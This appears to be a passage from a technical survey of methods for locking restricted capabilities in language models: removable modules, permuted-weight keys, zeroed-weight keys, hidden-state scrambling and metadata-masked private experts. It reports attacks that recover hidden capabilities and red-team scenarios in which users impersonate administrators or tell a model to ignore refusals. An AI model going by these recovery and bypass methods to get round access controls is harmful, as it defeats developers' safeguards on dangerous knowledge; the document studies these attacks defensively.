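The table gives compute ratios averaged over the five profiles. The "retrained" column gives the best result after an attacker fine-tunes the model on about 0.5 million tokens from a removed domain, repeated up to 200 times.

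| | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains | Removed, then retrained | Training compute | Models to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5× | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1× | 1, with modules |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1× | 1, with adapters |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1× | 5 |

Full fine-tuning performed about as well as GRAM and LoRA for the same training compute, but needs five stored models.

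With the baseline as the reference, switching on a GRAM module gives a recovery fraction of (0.965 − 0.543) / (1 − 0.543) = 0.92, compared with 0.96 for LoRA. Both also do better than data filtering on the retained domains. Roland and colleagues think GRAM benefits from transfer between domains, because it trains on all four while each filtered model trains on at most one. GRAM probably also benefited from its auxiliary factor of 3 or 4, which meant it trained on restricted text more often than the filtered models did.

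Before retraining, MaxEnt appears to remove the most capability. Retraining then raises its ratio from 0.46 to 0.91, close to that of a model that never went through unlearning, so most of the capability was still in the weights. The other methods recover much less. GRAM recovers somewhat more than LoRA or filtering, perhaps because its core, unlike the LoRA method's, trained on some restricted text.

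GRAM's ratio varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. With only the virology module on, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. If these figures are typical of the other profiles, the overall average implies a ratio of about 0.69 for virology when its module is off. Lisp looks unlike most other code, so the model learns little about it from other data. Cybersecurity papers share most of their language and ideas with general computing, so removing the module removes only what is specific to them.

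Roland and colleagues also looked at where the loss rose in three sample sentences, one each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing the module raised the loss mainly on technical terms such as "latency" and "fission", while ordinary words remained about as easy to predict.

### Switching on several modules

GRAM and LoRA perform similarly when a user has access to one domain, but differently when a user has access to several. In Jayaraman and colleagues' experiments, adapters interfered with one another when a user had access to several domains. The table compares a user who has access only to virology with a user who has access to all four domains.

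| | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

Adding the LoRAs together makes the model worse at virology and general text, and some of them add little. Cybersecurity scores 0.79 with all four LoRAs on, only slightly better than the 0.72 it scores without its own. When its modules are combined, GRAM loses only a few points on virology and about six on general text, even though at most one module ran at a time during training. Because the modules combine this well, one training run can serve all 16 possible profiles.

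Roland and colleagues say they can't clearly explain why GRAM's modules combine better. The type of module is probably not the reason. In an experiment with 100-million-weight models, they trained LoRAs with GRAM's procedure and small MLP blocks with the LoRA procedure, and the procedure affected the results much more than the type of module did. They ran this comparison with single modules, so it doesn't directly test combinations.

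On the children's stories, increasing the number of modules to 20 did little harm. Scores on general and retained topics stayed near 0.9, while those on removed topics rose modestly as each topic's share of the data shrank.

### Training with half the labels missing

A developer cannot label billions of documents perfectly. Some virology will pass as general text, so filtering will leave it in the training data. To measure the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million weights. They treated unlabelled text as general when using filtering and LoRA. With GRAM, they ran every module on the unlabelled text and let that text change every weight.

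| | General text | Removed domains | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removes much more of the restricted capability than the other two, even though its training did not specify which module should learn from an unlabelled document. Roland and colleagues attribute this result to absorption, an effect that Cloud and colleagues proposed.

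Suppose training on labelled papers has already made the virology module good at predicting virology terms. When the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, that module is running and already makes many of the right predictions. This leaves a smaller error, so training pushes the core less strongly to learn the same thing. The module also learns from the unlabelled paper, which strengthens the effect.

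Cloud and colleagues saw signs of absorption in a model where they had routed only the word "California" to one dimension of its internal vectors. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never routed.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in small models trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted domain. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked into the core fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. They also found from the gradients that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the weights set aside for Spanish. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the shared weights,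 so update size does not fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

Absorption requires the module to be running when the model trains on unlabelled text. *DEMix Layers* (2021) describes an earlier design with one expert block per domain, which developers can mix, add or remove. In the version Cloud and colleagues tested, only one expert ran at a time, so unlabelled restricted stories went to the general expert, which learned them. Deleting the restricted expert therefore removed the capability only if every story had a label. DEMix also has no shared core block, so each expert must learn basic language from its own data. In Roland and colleagues' test on children's stories, where the restricted topics were small, DEMix scored only 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on retained ones.

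GRAM's advantage with missing labels shrinks when an attacker retrains the model. Its ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.76 and its lead over filtering falls from 0.25 to 0.09, evidently because the core had learned something useful from the unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues also removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as papers that discuss viruses in unusual terms. If the classifier missed a whole kind, the module might never learn enough about that kind to absorb the rest.

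### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, increasing the general data from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens and keeping the restricted data at 1% of that amount. The table shows the profile that retains virology and removes the other three domains.

| Model size | Virology, GRAM | Removed, GRAM | Removed, filtering | Retrained, GRAM | Retrained, filtering |
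|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 200 million | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 800 million | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 1.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

LoRA follows almost the same course and ends at 0.41 on the removed domains, or 0.44 after retraining. The results for the two largest sizes come from a single run each.

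For all three methods, removal works better in larger models when each model is compared with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones learn more that is specific to a domain. But the larger models are still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones in absolute terms. A developer worried about a fixed level of dangerous skill therefore can't conclude from this relative improvement that a larger model without its module is safer.

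The improvement after retraining is partly due to the test's design, because the attacker always gets about 0.5 million tokens, which is 22% of a domain's training data for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with proportionally more data would recover more. The useful result is that GRAM stays close to filtering under the same attack.

The virology score of 1.51 at 5 billion weights is an anomaly. It would mean that GRAM had matched a baseline trained for 50% longer. Roland and colleagues trace it to a change in how they combined gradients. Large models process each batch in pieces and add up the gradients before changing any weights. For GRAM models below 5 billion weights, the team's way of doing this weakened the modules' training, so they raised the auxiliary factor to 3 or 4 to compensate. At 5 billion, they used a better method that kept each module's gradients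 separate, but they left the auxiliary factor high.

A test on a 200-million-weight model supports this explanation. With the auxiliary factor at 1, changing the method alone raised GRAM's score on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on removed domains at about 0.7. Roland and colleagues believe that, with suitable settings, the 5-billion-weight model would have scored about the same as filtering and LoRA, which reached 1.01 and 1.05.

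### Turning a module partly on

A module doesn't have to be fully on or off. In the 800-million-weight models, Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number t and left the other modules off:

h(out) = core(h(in)) + t · module(h(in))

As t increased from 0 to 1, the score on the module's domain rose steadily from its level with the module removed to about the baseline. Virology reached 0.98. The score on general text barely changed. LoRAs behaved the same way, with virology reaching 0.95.

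The developer could therefore offer partial access. However, the experiment measures only how well the model predicts text, so it doesn't show which questions a user could answer with a module at half strength. A setting that halves the gain in compute ratio might still leave the most dangerous facts available.

### A removable part for every document

GRAM needs a module for each domain, which would be impractical for a developer who wants to control access to millions of separate documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) shares the removable neurons among documents. Its model had 1 billion weights and was trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title seeded a random choice of 100 neurons from the pool, and the rest of the pool stayed off while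 the model read that article.

Ghosal and colleagues rely on interference between articles rather than masking an article's gradients from the shared neurons. The shared neurons train on every article, so other articles soon overwrite a fact found in only one. The fact lasts longer in neurons that train on few articles, so the model learns it there first. The shared neurons keep what many articles have in common.

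When they ran the model with the neurons of the most similar other article, it lost most facts found only in the original article but kept those that appeared elsewhere. The result closely matched a model retrained without the original article. In another model, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source. After they switched off that source's neurons, the model relearned the books no faster than a model that had never seen them.

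About 75,000 articles share each neuron in the Wikipedia pool, so a developer cannot give a customer one article's neurons as a self-contained file. The developer would have to control access on the server by choosing which neurons to run. When Ghosal and colleagues tested an article's facts, they supplied the right neurons themselves, but a service would need some way to find them for each question.

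### Limits and later work

The most basic limit of both GRAM and data filtering is that some capabilities are entangled, meaning that a permitted task and a restricted one depend on the same knowledge. If shared biology knowledge stays in the core, the locked model keeps part of the dangerous capability, but if it moves into the module, ordinary users lose knowledge they need for permitted tasks. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing can improve this trade-off but can't eliminate it.

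Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, offer some evidence that routing does improve it. They trained six models on Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps that used selective gradient masking from none to all. The more they used it, the more the models' internal vectors for biology differed from those for other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. For the same loss of biology, damage to other subjects in the best-separated models was about a quarter as large under two of the methods, and about three-quarters as large under the third. Entanglement is the likely cause, but the training may also have changed other properties of the models that could explain the difference.

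Roland and colleagues measure only loss, which usually predicts performance on real tasks but might not reveal a specific dangerous skill. They also stop after pretraining, although developers go on to train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This later training might strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. They have not applied GRAM to a production model, which they expect would take considerable engineering work.

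Another practical obstacle is that GRAM requires training from scratch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes gradient routing into adapters on a frozen pretrained model, in experiments with up to 32 billion weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also starts from pretrained models, measures their answers to questions, and continues through instruction training. Its method, REX, uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a learned router sends each token to a few of many small blocks.

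REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that the model uses much more for hazardous text than for general text. It trains the new experts on hazardous text and the original ones on general text. The developer then removes the new experts and applies RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal vectors for hazardous text, to remove hazardous knowledge left in the model. Finally, the developer puts the new experts back, trains the whole model to follow instructions, and removes the new experts again to make the public version.

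The table gives accuracy in per cent on WMDP, the set of four-option questions about hazardous subjects, after this instruction training. The recovery fraction uses the original model with the same instruction training as its reference.

| | Reference | With added experts | Without them | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 84.0 | 81.7 | 42.8 | 0.94 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 84.5 | 78.6 | 55.0 | 0.80 |
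| Gemma 4, biology | 78.8 | 76.4 | 41.3 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 55.3 | 50.3 | 27.3 | 0.82 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 59.1 | 55.8 | 29.8 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 51.1 | 45.1 | 34.0 | 0.65 |

Removing the experts lowered MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by at most 3.4 points. The separation therefore survived instruction training, but it was less complete for biology than for cybersecurity. Before that training, Intern-S2 without its added experts scored 29.6% on biology, close to chance. Afterwards it scored 55.0%, even though Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from the instruction data.

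Moving knowledge out of a pretrained model is harder than keeping it out from the start. When Jin and colleagues removed the new experts from Intern-S2, before the clean-up, its biology score fell only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Most of the remaining drop came from RMU, an unlearning method, but restoring the experts to the cleaned model brought the score back up to 61.9%.

These results apply when the developer does the instruction training with the added experts in place to absorb hazardous knowledge. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes the public version does not have those experts, so whatever the model relearns goes into the remaining weights.

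## Keys that rearrange or complete the model's own weights

With removable blocks and adapters, the developer must withhold some weights from ordinary users. A developer could instead release every weight and keep secret only how some of them should be arranged. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls a model built this way a Tiered Language Model. As downloaded, it works like an ordinary language model. Authorised users also get a key, which lists the parts of the model to swap with one another. The swaps move about 5% of the weights and turn the public model into the keyed model, which has the restricted capability.

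*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) used a secret permutation to hide one image classifier inside another. El Feghali and colleagues later applied the idea to language models because a little training can remove password locks, which depend on the prompt.

### Swapping parts between layers

The key swaps pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP neurons, along with all their weights. An attention head is a part of an attention block with its own weights for gathering information from other tokens. An MLP neuron has one set of weights that reads a token's vector and another that writes a result back. The values of the weights stay the same, and repeating the swaps restores the public model exactly, according to McGill-NLP's page for *TLM-70M*, one of the released models.

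Every swap is between different layers. An MLP block adds up its neurons' outputs, and the order doesn't affect the sum, so swapping two neurons within a layer would change nothing. A neuron moved to another layer receives different input and acts at a different stage of the computation.

### Why a finished model cannot take a key

The swaps disrupt a model that was not trained for them. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, a finished model, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 74.7% to 50.8% and it gained no new capability.

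Further training only partly repairs the damage. El Feghali and colleagues took an ordinary model with 180 million weights, applied the swaps and trained it on Spanish. Its loss on English text started above 5, compared with about 3.1 for a keyed model of the same size, and never fell to the keyed model's level.

*LLA* (2025) describes a method that locks an entire generative model after training by adding key-controlled permutations, so that it works properly only on a chip containing the right key. Ordinary users, who lack the key, therefore have no working model. A tiered model has to work both with and without the key, so the developer trains both arrangements of its weights from the start.

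### The two training stages

The first stage is pretraining on public text. The training program runs each batch through the model twice, once in the public arrangement and once with the swaps applied. If S stands for the weights the key moves and R for all the others, the gradients are

gradient for S = gradient of the keyed model's loss

gradient for R = ½ · gradient of the public model's loss + ½ · gradient of the keyed model's loss

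The public model also uses S, but its loss updates only R, so it learns to rely less on S. This prepares it for the second stage, when S changes again.

In that stage, the developer freezes R and trains the keyed model on private data, changing only S. These changes could still affect the public model, so the loss includes a penalty:

L = loss of the keyed model on private text + β · KL(public model before, public model now)

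KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over public text. It is zero if the public model's predictions match those it made at the end of pretraining, and grows as they drift. El Feghali and colleagues set β to 0.1. With a smaller β, the keyed model learned more from the private data, but earlier behaviour drifted further.

| Stage | What changes the weights the key moves | What changes the other weights |
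|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The keyed model's loss | Both models' losses, equally |
| Private training | The keyed model's loss and the penalty | Nothing |

To compute the penalty, the developer must keep a copy of the pretrained model in memory. El Feghali and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with ordinary training on public text in both arrangements. The keyed model then learned Spanish better, but the public model was slightly less stable.

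### Spanish, instructions and invented biographies

They pretrained models with 180 million and 650 million weights on English web text, then tested three kinds of private capability. In the first test, the larger model trained on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed model's loss on Spanish fell steadily, while the public model's did not improve. Neither model got worse at English.

The keyed model continued the prompt "La capital de España es" in grammatical Spanish but did not name the capital correctly. The public model repeated fragments of the prompt. In a separate comparison at 180 million weights, the keyed model reached about the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model in which the same set of weights was trained without swaps, so the recovery fraction relative to that model is close to 1.

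In the second test, the 650-million-weight model was trained on instructions with sample answers, and another language model judged its responses. The keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 training steps, while the public model's fell to about 15%. These rates add up to about 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the two models with each other. If so, the keyed model became much better than the public one at following instructions, but the test doesn't show how it compares with other chatbots.

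The third test used 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. El Feghali and colleagues wrote each biography in all 24 orders of its four statements and trained the 180-million-weight model on the 9,600 texts. They then gave the model three of a person's statements and asked it to complete the fourth. The keyed model recalled every biography perfectly, while the public model's score stayed at zero.

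### Training cost and key size

Running every batch twice roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining, but the keyed model doesn't need to run on every batch. When it ran on one batch in 20, the extra computation fell to about 5%. The public model was unaffected, and the keyed model did nearly as well as when it ran on every batch. After private training, its loss on Spanish was almost the same however often it had run during pretraining.

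The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. This figure comes from training with the keyed model running on every batch. If it also holds when the keyed model runs on one batch in 20, the public model needs about 11% more computation in total to match an ordinary model (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11).

The key itself is very small because it lists positions and contains no weights. If a model has N neurons and the key makes k swaps among them, the number of possible keys is

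M = N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2ᵏ · k!)

With six neurons and two swaps, there are 45 possible keys, so six bits can specify one. El Feghali and colleagues count the bits this way for the neurons and again for the attention heads, then add the two results. They compare the total with the size of a LoRA that has 1% as many weights as the model. When the model had 180 million weights, this LoRA learned Spanish about as well as the keyed model did.

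| Model size | LoRA | Permutation key | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB | 560 |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB | 859 |
| 1 billion | 16 MiB | 16.70 KiB | 995 |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB | 7,378 |

The key sizes assume an ideal encoding, but the actual files are larger because they list every swap as text. The figures for models above 650 million weights are calculations, since the team did not train tiered models that large. The key could be far smaller than the table shows. Guo and colleagues generate their permutation from a seed of a few hundred bits, and a developer could do the same here because the swaps are random.

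The key can be this small because everything the keyed model learned in private training, including Spanish, is stored in the weights that everyone downloads. A LoRA, by contrast, has to store what it learned in its own weights, so a developer who withholds the LoRA also withholds the learned Spanish ability.

Applying a key took less than 4 milliseconds for models of up to 1 billion weights and about 41 milliseconds for one with 30 billion. The current software rewrites the weights each time. A server that handles public and authorised requests together would need software that can read the same weights in either order. El Feghali and colleagues propose such software but have not built it.

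### Several levels of access

A tiered model can have more than one key. El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180-million-weight model with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights. They then trained it on German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, with an extra penalty that kept each new language from damaging the earlier ones. All three languages remained available with the right keys, and the public model's loss varied by less than 0.005.

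The levels are cumulative. A user at the second level applies the first two keys and gets both German and Turkish, and a user at the third level gets all three languages. This suits an organisation with graded security clearances, but not one that wants to give a lawyer only law and a doctor only medicine. Removable blocks allow that kind of separate access.

### Attacks on the released weights

Because anyone can download the weights, an attacker can train them, inspect them and try keys. El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks on the model that had memorised the 400 biographies.

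In one test, the attacker knows half the biographies and trains the public model on them without the key. The model soon memorised that half, but its score on the other half stayed at zero after 100 passes through the data. Two models that had not previously been trained on any of the biographies gave the same result, so the biographies hidden in the public model gave the attacker no advantage.

El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with password-locked models, in which a small amount of training restored the hidden performance. But the hidden capabilities in those models were general skills, such as programming, where learning to solve one problem helps a model solve the next. Learning one invented person's salary doesn't help a model work out another's, so training on half the biographies can recover the rest only if it happens to reactivate memories already in the weights.

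This can happen with some locks. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a similar attack on models that had learned random birthdays and then gone through unlearning. Training on some of the birthdays brought back a large share of the others after RMU, but less than 35% after two other unlearning methods. The zero for the tiered model is therefore good evidence that its lock resists this kind of reactivation.

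It is weaker evidence about skills, because an attacker with enough Spanish text could teach the public model Spanish whether or not the weights already contained any. The researchers did not test whether the hidden Spanish helps, which would require training the public model on a little Spanish and comparing it with a tiered model that had never learned the language. They also did not run the equivalent test for following instructions.

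In another attack, the attacker knows part of the key. El Feghali and colleagues tested this by applying random subsets of the correct swaps and averaging the results of 100 attempts at each subset size. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. This threshold may also be specific to exact facts. Qwen-3-8B kept much of its general knowledge with 5% of its weights in the wrong places, so a skill might return more gradually as an attacker learned more of the key.

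The last attack tries to identify the weights that the key moves. After private training, the neurons in the key tended to have smaller weights than the rest. A simple search based on size identified the key's heads and neurons with an F1 score of 0.54, where 1 would mean finding all of them with no false alarms. The researchers made the search easier by specifying how many heads and neurons to find. A perfect list would leave an attacker far fewer keys to try, but the attacker would still have to work out which heads and neurons to swap with each other.

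### Limits of tiered models

El Feghali and colleagues stress that their models are small and that larger ones may leak in new ways. Their three capabilities are stand-ins for dangerous ones, because models this small can't do anything dangerous enough to test directly. The team also offers no mathematical proof of security. An attacker with more computing power could search systematically for the permutation, study the model's activations or combine several clues, but the team tested none of these attacks.

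A leaked key would be harder to deal with than a leaked password for a hosted model. The developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, so anyone with the key could use the restricted capability in those copies indefinitely. A new key would protect only a newly trained model. Leaks have not mattered so far, because McGill-NLP publishes the keys with its research models so that others can study both arrangements.

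### AdaLoc: a key made of missing weights

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a method that locks a finished model by removing some of its weights. AdaLoc ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of their weights' absolute values and replaces the weights of the top 5% with zeros. The removed weights are the key, and putting them back restores the model.

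This key's secret is the values that replace the zeros. Unlike in a permutation, the positions are not secret, because anyone can see where the zeros are. AdaLoc also locks the whole model, so an ordinary user gets nothing useful in any domain.

Wang, Ma and colleagues designed AdaLoc for models that their owners keep updating. With earlier locks of this kind, fine-tuning the locked model on a new task could make it work without the key. AdaLoc confines every official update to the weights in the key. The rest of the model never changes, so it remains unusable without the key. The owner can deliver an update by sending authorised users new key values.

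This works only if 5% of the weights can learn the new task. Large weights strongly affect the output and tend to change most during fine-tuning. Training only the largest 5% of weights in DenseNet-121, an image classifier, gave 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Full fine-tuning gave 82.0%, training a random 5% gave 51.9%, and training the smallest 5% gave 28.4%.

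The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-152, a larger image classifier, after updates for new tasks. The last column covers three earlier locks.

| | Full fine-tuning | AdaLoc, with key | AdaLoc, no key | Earlier locks, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1 | 92.6 | 10.0 | 82–90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 10.0 | 80–93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 1.0 | 76–87 |

Without the key, AdaLoc's accuracy is at chance on all three tasks. The key's recovery fraction relative to full fine-tuning is between 0.96 and 1.02. The results on text are less consistent. On TweetEval, which tests whether a model can recognise the sentiment of tweets, updating only the key gives scores 1.6 to 8.3 points below full fine-tuning.

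Wang, Ma and colleagues also gave an attacker the locked model and up to 20% of the training data. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to at most 6.1% on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures are surprisingly low, because Fashion-MNIST is an easy set of clothing pictures and a simple classifier trained from scratch on a fifth of it would normally score around 80%. The attack was therefore probably weak, and its failure is little evidence of what a competent attacker could recover.

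They tested only models that choose among labels and left language models that generate text to future work. The size of the key could be an obstacle for language models. They want to store the key in a protected area of the user's processor, where applications typically have about 10 megabytes available. For a language model with 8 billion weights, a 5% key would contain 400 million weights, or about 800 megabytes at two bytes each.

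### K-OTG: scrambling the model's last vector

K-OTG, Khan's system with separate keys for general use, programming and maths, leaves the weights in place and scrambles a vector the model computes. Just before a language model predicts the next token, it has a final vector h, called the hidden state, which its output layer converts into a score for every token. K-OTG adds a step on the server that multiplies h by a matrix T. This matrix shuffles the numbers in h, reverses some of their signs and applies three reflections. None of these operations loses information, so the inverse matrix undoes them exactly:

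h · T · T⁻¹ = h

With the right key, the output layer receives h and the model answers normally; otherwise it receives a scrambled vector. The server creates a new T for each authorised request from a secret and a random number, so an outsider cannot work out one matrix and reuse it. Khan's published formula applies only T⁻¹ to authorised requests, so the code presumably applies T first. In a test of six prompts, each run with five random numbers, the answer to each prompt stayed the same.

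Khan also trains a LoRA on two versions of each example. One includes the key in the prompt and has the correct answer as its target output. The other omits the key, and its target output is a marker showing that the request is blocked.

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and speed in tokens per second.

| | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, with key | Perplexity, no key | Speed, original | Speed, K-OTG |
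|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.9 | 31.1 | 1,250,000 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.5 | 29.8 | 988,000 | 26.5 | 16.0 |

The very high perplexity without the key doesn't show how much the scrambling contributes, because a model trained to output only the block marker would give ordinary text a very low probability even if its hidden state were intact. The scrambling step makes the model about 40% slower, though Khan expects better-optimised code to reduce the slowdown.

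In normal use, the server doesn't run the model for a request without a key and returns the block marker instead. The protection therefore comes from the server's check, and Khan assumes that nobody can bypass the added step. Someone who steals the weights and the LoRA can run them without that step, which leaves only an ordinary password lock.

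## Deciding at serving time who gets the module

K-OTG, like any adapter or removable block that a company hosts, depends on a server that checks each request before the model answers it. If the server attaches a module for the wrong person, that person gets the restricted capability, however carefully the developer trained the module.

### From an approved identity to a running module

When a user logs in, an identity service confirms who they are, and a policy service then looks up what they may use. The server attaches the result to the request in a metadata field, which is separate from the text and which the user cannot edit. The software that runs the model reads this field to decide which weights to use.

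The decision has to rest on metadata because users write the prompt. Anyone can type "I am a licensed security researcher", and a model that judges such claims may accept a false one. Using software that reads only the metadata field avoids this risk.

In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) built and tested a system that switches on the private module only if a field called "allow_private" holds the logical value true. If the field is missing or misspelt, or holds a number, a list or the word "true" as text, the server refuses access. A fault in the identity service therefore locks out authorised users instead of admitting everyone.

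Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. A batch of eight might contain four authorised requests, so a single switch for the whole batch would be wrong for half the requests. Huang and Singh's server carries a separate permission for each request through the layers that have private modules. It also logs the use of those modules for each request, because private computation done for the wrong user might not show up in a batch total.

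Cached computation can also leak a module's effects. As a model reads a prompt, each attention block computes vectors for every token. The server caches these vectors and can reuse them when another request begins with the same text. If an authorised request runs a private module in layer 46, layer 47's cached vectors carry some of the module's effect, because the server computes them from layer 46's output. A denied request that reused them would benefit from the module without running it. Huang and Singh therefore label each cache with the permission and model version that produced it, and the server rejects any cache whose label doesn't match the new request.

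### Private experts behind a mask

Huang and Singh start from finished mixture-of-experts models, the type REX uses, in which the router picks the experts with the highest scores for each token. They freeze the whole model and add a pool of private experts to two of its layers. In those layers, the server adds a mask to the router's scores before the router chooses:

chosen experts = the k highest values of (score + mask)

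For an authorised request, the mask is 0 for private experts and −∞ for public ones, and for a denied request the values are swapped. If the best private expert scores 3 and the best public expert scores 2, a router without a mask would pick the private expert for everyone. With the mask, the private expert's score becomes −∞ for a denied user, so the router picks the public expert. The router cannot override the authorisation decision because no score is high enough to offset the mask.

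The main experiments use Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights. Huang and Singh added 16 private experts to each of two layers, for a total of 151 million weights, or about 0.5% of the model. They trained these experts on 8,524 examples of tool use, in which a model has to call the right function in outside software with the right inputs. Tool use is a harmless stand-in for a capability that a developer would want to restrict.

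They then tested separately whether the private experts stay off for denied requests, whether the public model stays unchanged, and whether the private experts improve the answers. A system can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

### Whether the private experts stay off

The access test had 64 scenarios. In some, users told the model to ignore the refusal, posed as administrators or named the private experts in their prompts. In others, the metadata was missing or malformed, authorised and denied requests alternated within a batch, or a denied request arrived with an authorised user's cache. The scenarios produced 152 access decisions, of which 56 should have granted access and 96 should have refused it. No private expert ran in any of the 96. To check the server's log, Huang and Singh attached independent counters to the private experts, and the log and counters both recorded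 11,616 inputs.

This zero differs in kind from a low jailbreak success rate because prompt text never reaches the code that sets the mask, so a cleverer prompt cannot change it. The scenarios test whether that code has bugs, and 96 correct refusals are good evidence that it has no obvious ones. The refusals are not evidence about an attacker who takes over the identity service or the server, which Huang and Singh assume cannot happen. Huang and Singh also did not examine whether response times or memory use reveal anything about the private experts.

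For comparison, Huang and Singh trained a LoRA with almost the same number of weights on the same data and put it behind a switch controlled by the same kind of metadata. With the switch off, the counters still recorded 1,225 calls to the LoRA's matrices. That is only 0.04% of the 2.9 million calls recorded with the switch on, but an operator who trusted the switch would have assumed there were none. Huang and Singh do not explain what caused these calls.

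The calls may have done no harm. On an external test of tool use, the model scored 54.7% with the LoRA switched off, the same as with the private experts denied. The fault is also specific to one implementation. A server that never loads an adapter for a denied user cannot call it, so the result is a reason to count how often a module runs rather than to avoid adapters.

### Whether the public model stays unchanged

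Huang and Singh excluded every public weight from training. They computed a fingerprint of those weights before and after each of three training runs, and the fingerprint never changed. Adding the module therefore cannot have made the model worse for ordinary users or taught it anything new.

However, the public model may still have the restricted capability. Qwen passed half of the outside test before Huang and Singh added anything. Their mask controls access only to the newly trained part, and they warn companies not to market a refusal as proof that a user can't get the capability from the public model.

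When Huang and Singh ran the public model and the denied model separately, the two models' outputs differed on 99 of the outside test's 100 tasks, even though the weights were unchanged and no private expert had run. Differences in how a server batches and rounds its calculations can cause this. An auditor who compared only the answers might have suspected a leak, which is another reason to record which modules run.

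### Whether the private experts help

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly. The training data comes from ToolMind, though the test tasks are new. ToolFailBench is the outside test. CCTU contains tool-use problems with complicated constraints. Huang and Singh added private experts to a second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in the same way.

| | Tasks | Public model | Private experts on | LoRA |
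|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ToolMind | 100 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen, ToolFailBench | 75 | 50.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, CCTU | 160 | 15.0 | 14.4 | – |
| DeepSeek, ToolMind | 100 | 9.0 | 36.0 | – |

The 5.0-point gain on ToolMind comes from five tasks that the model solved only with the private experts, and there were no tasks it solved only without them. If the experts made no difference, all five tasks would favour them by chance one time in 32, so the evidence is weak.

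The gain of 21.3 points on ToolFailBench is much better supported, but some of it is probably noise between runs. The public model scored 50.7% and the denied model scored 54.7%, although both have the same active weights. Measured against the denied model, the gain is 17.3 points. Huang and Singh also had three other language models grade the answers without being shown which system had produced them, and the gain over the public model was then 18.7 points.

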